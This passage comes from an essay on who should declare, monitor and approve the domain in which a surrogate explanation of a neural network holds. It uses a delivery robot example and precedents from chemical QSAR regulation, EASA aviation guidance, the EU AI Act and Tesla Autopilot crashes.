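The builder is well placed to write the first draft because it knows which inputs it tested. But it may never have seen the delivery routes, and it can't know that the manufacturer will retrain the network next month, after which the list would describe the old network. The assessor has the least to gain from where the boundary is drawn, but it also knows the least about this robot and has to rely on the others' records.

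One organisation can fill several of these roles. Anthropic's interpretability researchers, for example, build surrogates of models that their company trains and deploys. Such an organisation has the knowledge needed to define the domain, but also most of the incentives to define it in a way that suits itself.

### Too narrow and too broad

As in the low-sun example, a builder can raise the agreement rate by leaving difficult inputs out of the domain. On the school route, the list and the network disagreed in at most 2 percent of crowded moments and 0.06 percent of all others. Excluding crowded moments would lower the builder's disagreement rate from about 0.1 to 0.06 percent. But a person is most likely to be in the robot's path when the pavement is crowded. Crowded moments make up 20 percent of inputs on that route, so the delivery company's robot would be outside the domain at least a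 fifth of the time.

The manufacturer and the delivery company have more reason to define the domain broadly. If someone deletes "dry" from the scope statement, the company can deliver on wet evenings, and the reported agreement rate stays at 0.1 percent because nobody has tested on wet pavement. The same company can even declare a narrow domain in its safety file and a broad one in its brochure.

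A domain that is too narrow is easier to notice than one that is too broad. When the domain is too narrow, more inputs fall outside it, which raises the bound and makes the robot stop more often, so the deployer will complain. An overly broad domain lowers the calculated bound and keeps the robot moving, so only someone who tests the added inputs or investigates an accident will discover the mistake. This is a good reason to require more independence from those who approve a wider domain than from those who propose a smaller one.

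### Chemical safety: one check for the model and another for each prediction

Chemicals regulators have worked with declared domains for two decades. A quantitative structure-activity relationship model, or QSAR, predicts a property of a chemical, such as its toxicity, from the chemical's structure. In 2004, OECD member countries agreed on the *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models*, under which a QSAR considered by a regulator should come with a defined property to predict, an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, suitable measures of performance and, if possible, an interpretation of the mechanism. Like surrogates, QSARs need a defined domain because they simplify, and so can give reliable predictions only for some kinds of structure, property and mechanism.

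Under REACH, the EU's chemicals law, a company may submit a model's prediction instead of a test only if the substance falls within the model's domain. reachonline.eu's *Qualitative or Quantitative structure-activity relationship ((Q)SAR)* lists three other conditions: someone has established the model's scientific validity, the result is adequate for its purpose, and the company documents the method.

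The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) divides the work among three parties. The developer describes the model and its domain on one form, and the user describes each prediction on another. The regulator assesses the model and the prediction separately, because even a valid model can produce unacceptable predictions. The regulator can reuse its assessment of the model for later predictions, but has to repeat it for a different regulatory purpose.

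In *OECD QSAR Assessment Framework in REACH dossier evaluation*, a set of answers from a March 2024 webinar, the European Chemicals Agency explains why it does not plan to publish its assessments of models. In the past, companies that learned that a model was acceptable expected all of its predictions to be valid, even though the claim was limited in scope.

If a substance is clearly outside the domain, the OECD tells regulators to disregard the prediction unless there is a valid justification for using it, such as a laboratory test being technically impossible. For substances near the boundary, the decision depends on other evidence of reliability, such as how well the model predicts similar chemicals. ECHA will not reject a prediction merely because one parameter is slightly out of range, if the model does well on good comparison chemicals and nothing else is wrong.

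ECHA also accepts whatever definition of the domain the developer supplies. Experts have disagreed for years about how best to define one, and the regulators who wrote the framework did not want to settle the question without the developers. Accepting any definition could encourage developers to draw narrow domains, since the OECD notes that a narrower domain generally improves measured performance. The separate reliability check limits the benefit of doing so, because assessors examine the same important aspects of a prediction wherever the developer drew the boundary.

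Two of ECHA's other practices would also work well for surrogates. ECHA usually rejects predictions from the Danish QSAR Database because it shows whether a substance is inside the domain but not why, so nobody can check the verdict independently. A robot's monitor that logs only "inside" or "outside" would have the same defect. ECHA also does not accept the absence of a warning as sufficient evidence of safety. Some QSARs search a molecule for fragments associated with harm, and may find none only because they have no information about a fragment it contains. Similarly, the rule list may output "move" because its rules establish that the way is clear, or only because no rule covers what is there.

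### Aviation: the applicant proposes and the authority reviews

In aviation, the applicant, the company seeking approval for a system, writes the first version of the system's domain. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, EASA, the European aviation regulator, asks the applicant to define the operating conditions of the whole system and then a more detailed operational design domain (ODD) for the machine-learning part. Experts in the system and in machine learning should check whether the ODD's parameters and ranges are correct and complete.

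EASA allows the ODD to cover only the part of the system's domain where the model performs well enough, and engineers may stop refining the ODD once the model meets its performance requirements. The applicant must still trace the ODD's parameters back to those of the whole system, and report requirements that emerge during the machine-learning work to the people responsible for the safety assessment. The excluded conditions therefore remain in the system's domain, where another part of the system has to handle them. A surrogate's builder could follow the same rule by listing every condition in which the robot operates but the surrogate's claim does not hold.

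EASA's guidance covers only models that stay fixed after approval, but the agency also asks applicants to look for drift in recorded data. If a company finds drift and retrains its model, the retrained model is no longer the one EASA approved.

None of this is binding law yet. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It covers AI that assists people or works with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that public comments had closed in March and EASA had still to respond. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. A draft extension of the guidance, open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026), also covers systems that operate with nobody present.

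In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA suggests questions to ask applicants early on, including where the boundaries of the intended operational domain lie, what the system should not be used for, and how they will detect drift and misuse after deployment. Authorities should also ask themselves what evidence they can review directly and what may need independent assessment. A regulator without machine-learning specialists could review the form of a surrogate's domain but would struggle to tell whether a missing parameter mattered.

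### The EU AI Act: the provider's purpose and the deployer's changes

The nearest equivalent to an "operational design domain" in the EU's AI Act, which does not use that term, is a system's intended purpose. The provider has to specify this purpose. A provider is the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the intended purpose includes the specific context and conditions of use, as given in the instructions, the technical documentation, and the provider's promotional and sales materials. Because all of these count as evidence of what the provider intended, it is harder for a provider to declare a narrow domain in the technical documentation while advertising a broader one.

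If a system is "high-risk", the Act's category with the strictest requirements, the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) must follow the provider's instructions. According to the law firm Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), deployers must also monitor the system's operation, assign competent people to oversee it, and, if a risk appears, inform those concerned and suspend use.

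Under the European Commission's text of *Article 25*, a deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or makes another system high-risk by changing its purpose. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

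Suppose the delivery robot is high-risk and its instructions limit it to dry pavement. If the delivery company retrains the network for rain, and the manufacturer's assessment did not foresee this, the company may become the provider and take on the provider's duties. If the company sends the robot out in the rain without retraining it, the company breaks the instructions, but it is less clear that the company becomes the provider, because the robot was already high-risk and nobody has modified it.

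An amendment in July 2026 specified that the original provider must give a new provider enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and grant targeted access for testing and validation. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Someone changing a surrogate's domain would need the same documentation, disclosures and access.

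These rules are law but do not apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, the deployer's duties begin on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for the high-risk systems covered by Annex I, which concerns products that other EU safety laws already regulate. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* gives the same schedule for the whole section on providers and deployers, including Article 25.

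### Driver assistance: a written limit without a barrier

In May 2016, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. Tesla had designed Autopilot for highways without cross traffic, but drivers could use it on others. In 2017, the US National Transportation Safety Board, which can make recommendations but cannot impose rules, asked Tesla and other carmakers to add safeguards that confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

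A very similar crash killed the driver of a Tesla Model 3 in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019, again on a road with cross traffic. In its 2020 report, the board named Tesla's failure to limit where drivers could use the system as a contributing factor. It also criticised the federal road-safety regulator for having no way to verify that carmakers had installed such limits. Tesla had told the board that operating limits do not apply to driver-assistance systems because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use them.

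The driver chose the conditions without the carmaker's knowledge of the system's weaknesses. Tesla's position has some logic, since the driver can see the road and the carmaker can't, but a driver who sees a junction ahead doesn't necessarily know that the system is poor at detecting lorries that cross it. Tesla had also written the limits down without enforcing them. The robot's third premise, that every input it meets is in the declared domain, would be just as weak if it rested on an instruction to keep the robot indoors on wet days that a busy manager could ignore.

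### Why these precedents fit explanations poorly

Outsiders can compare a QSAR's predictions with laboratory tests, and a driver-assistance system's behavior with what happens on the road. A surrogate's results have to agree with those of the network it approximates. This makes some checks easier, because running the network takes moments, whereas a toxicity test can take months. But a surrogate can faithfully copy a dangerous network, so an authority that approved the surrogate's domain would not be approving the network itself.

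The network a surrogate describes can also change. A chemical's toxicity stays the same from year to year, so regulators can keep using an old model of it, but the evidence about the rule list no longer applies once the manufacturer updates the robot's network. None of the chemical regulators' checks would detect the update, so whoever maintains a surrogate's domain needs advance notice of changes to the network.

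Chemical assessors can study each substance individually, but the robot makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so a monitor has to apply the equivalent of the prediction check automatically. The monitor also needs a fixed boundary. ECHA can accept a substance slightly outside the domain because an expert has looked at similar ones, but a monitor that accepts a speed of 2.1 metres per second has raised its limit from 2 to 2.1.

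The consequences of leaving the domain also differ. A company can test a chemical that falls outside a QSAR's domain. The robot has no time for a test, so it either stops or continues without the explanation, depending on what other evidence supports the network.

Most of these rules concern outputs. The OECD asks for an interpretation of the mechanism only "if possible" and does not reject models that lack one. When someone uses a surrogate to explain how a network works, the mechanism matters most, and the domain has to include the interventions under which the explanation holds. Regulators have little experience with such domains. The division of labour is still useful for surrogates, but assessors can't use chemical and aviation rules to decide which internal tests to require.

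### A winter on the delivery routes

Suppose that winter arrives and the robot's share of inputs outside the domain rises from 2 to 30 percent. The monitor still catches 95 percent of them, w is still 5, and e is still at most 0.1 percent. The monitor misses 5 percent of 30 percent, or 1.5 percent of all inputs, so the bound on disagreement becomes

1.5% + 5 × 0.1% = 2%.

In autumn the limit on undetected disagreements was 0.6 percent of inputs, or 216 an hour. It is now 720 an hour, although the network, the list and the monitor are the same. The robot correctly switches to its fallback for 28.5 percent of inputs. False alarms on 1 percent of the 70 percent that need no fallback add 0.7 points, so the robot stops on about 29 percent of inputs.

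The delivery company does not see the 30 percent directly. It sees alarms, and if r is the share of inputs that set one off, it can estimate the share outside as

q = (r − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01).

In a sample of 400 independent moments, the company would expect about 12 alarms in autumn and 117 in winter. The winter figure gives q = (0.292 − 0.01)/0.94, or 30 percent. One week of records would be enough to establish a change this large. The estimate uses the monitor's tested detection rate, so it will be too low if winter brings inputs that the monitor is worse at recognising.

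A company whose robots stop almost a third of the time has a reason to make the monitor less sensitive. If the new setting caught only half of the outside inputs, justified fallback would drop from 28.5 to 15 percent of the time. But the monitor would miss the other half, and the bound would rise to 15.5 percent.

Deleting "dry pavement" from the scope statement looks even more attractive. Suppose that 24 of the 30 points come from pavement that is wet but not frozen, and 6 from ice and snow. With wet pavement declared inside the domain, only 6 percent of inputs are outside, and the bound appears to fall to

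5% × 6% + 5 × 0.1% = 0.8%.

But the edit produced no evidence about wet pavement, and the monitor no longer flags it. The bound therefore has to include the whole 24 percent for those inputs, which makes it 24.8 percent. The edit lowered the stated bound from 2 to 0.8 percent, but the bound that the evidence supports is now more than twelve times as large as before.

Widening the domain properly takes longer. People first have to walk beside the robots to collect recordings on wet pavement, because the robots aren't allowed to deliver there alone. Suppose the recordings show that the network brakes for objects within 3 metres when the ground is wet, while the list's threshold is 1.5 metres. The builder can change the threshold to 3 metres if it has rained in the last six hours. The builder then has to test the new list on new recordings from the whole proposed domain, including dry pavement,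 because the surrogate has changed.

The builder also has to recheck that the list is safe. A robot moving at speed v that slows at a steady rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 2 metres per second, this is 1 metre if wet pavement allows a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and 4 metres if ice allows only 0.5. Braking at 3 metres therefore stops the robot in time on wet pavement but not on ice. Even if the list and the network agreed on ice, both would be dangerous there, so ice stays outside the domain.

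If 3,000 independent tests of the new list show no disagreements, and engineers confirm that the refitted monitor still catches 95 percent of outside inputs, the 0.8 percent bound holds. The robot then goes into fallback on 6.6 percent of inputs, including false alarms. Both figures are lower than the old domain's in winter.

### Who reports, pauses, retests and approves

One way to divide this work is to have the builder propose a domain, require the deployer to report what happens in use, and let an independent party make the final decision on any expansion of the domain.

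| Action | Who | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Delivery company | Sends the alarm log and a random sample of recordings every week; reports at once if the estimated share outside passes 5 percent |
| Give notice | Manufacturer | Tells everyone before it changes the network or a sensor |
| Pause or shrink the domain | Any of the five parties | Takes effect immediately; the earlier failures stay on the record |
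| Retest | Builder | Uses recordings that the assessor has selected and the builder has not seen |
| Approve a wider domain | Independent assessor, and the regulator where people could be seriously hurt | Only after new tests of the list's safety, its agreement with the network and the monitor |

The arrangement resembles the one in chemical safety, but with a stricter rule for expanding the domain. Each party handles the part it has the information for. The delivery company cannot approve its own exception on a busy evening, and the builder cannot pick its own test recordings. Anyone can pause the robot because a pause does less harm than an accident. Earlier failures must stay on the record, which discourages the builder from shrinking the domain to hide them.

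The objections are serious. A deployer that reports a problem may lose its service, so it has a reason not to look very hard for one. Automatic reporting from the monitor's log helps, but not with failures that the monitor misses. An assessor whose fees come from the builder may be lenient. A regulator is biased towards refusing, because people will blame it for an accident but rarely for deliveries that did not happen. Refusing is not always safer, because vans, which also hit people, may make the deliveries instead.

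Delay may be the biggest practical drawback. With 20 robots making 10 trips a day, collecting one moment from each of 3,000 trips takes 15 days. If the assessor wants all 3,000 from wet trips and only one day in three is wet enough, collection takes about 45 days, and half the winter is gone before the assessor begins its review.

It would help if the parties agreed in summer on the wet-pavement domain they expect to need, the tests it must pass and who will select the recordings. The assessor would then only have to check the results when the rain comes. The AI Act allows for this, because a change that the provider foresaw in its original assessment is not a substantial modification. An unforeseen change would still have to go through the full process.

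Independent approval would also be excessive for many surrogates. EASA argues that the effort should match both the safety risk and how heavily people rely on the system, and that a tool may not need its own qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. By this standard, researchers who use a surrogate to suggest experiments on a network need to write down its domain but don't need permission to change it, since the experiments will expose its errors. The case for independent approval seems stronger than the objections when a surrogate is used to justify sending unsupervised robots among pedestrians, mainly because normal operation won't reveal that the domain is too broad until someone gets hurt.

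### Models whose developers cannot list their uses

All these arrangements depend on somebody being able to say what the system is for. The developer of a general-purpose language model cannot do this, because its customers may use the same model to draft contracts, write software and answer patients' questions. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that the intended purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems can be harder to discern, which makes their risk category harder to determine too. It warns that operators need to anticipate which changes will trigger new obligations, but this is hard to do when the original purpose was vague.

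A developer can still declare a domain for a surrogate of such a model, but the domain has to describe inputs instead of uses. For example, the developer could limit a claim about a replacement model to English prompts of up to 2,000 words, without images or external tools, and publish the distribution it drew its test prompts from. A customer can then compare its own prompts with that description.

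The developer's average may be of little use to the customer. Suppose the developer compares the surrogate with the model on 3,000 prompts and finds no disagreements, so e is at most 0.1 percent. Three of the prompts are questions from patients. A hospital that uses the model only for such questions has made them 1,000 times as common as in the tests, so w is at least 1,000 and w × e is 100 percent. The three relevant tests alone give a bound of 63 percent. The hospital needs thousands of comparisons on patients' questions, even though all its inputs are inside the declared domain.

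Someone therefore has to declare and test a smaller domain for each important use, and the deployer knows that use best. But comparing a replacement model's internals with the original's requires access to the original's activations, which customers of a closed model normally lack. Article 25 of the EU AI Act may help in high-risk cases, because it requires a model's supplier and the system's provider to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. The required access might not include activations, because the Act also protects trade secrets.

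According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the code requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assign internal responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They also have to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. For a surrogate, this could mean that the team relying on the explanation owns the risk that the domain is wrong, another team tracks how the model's use is changing, and a third checks the evidence before anyone extends the claim.

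Having a separate internal team check the evidence is better than letting the interpretability team approve its own domain, and an internal team can examine weights and activations that the company would not show to outsiders. But that team still works for a company that benefits from a broad claim. Outside reviewers could check a claim about a surrogate more independently if developers gave them more than the finished report. They would need at least the test prompts, the cases where the surrogate and the network disagreed, and the ability to run both models on their own prompts.
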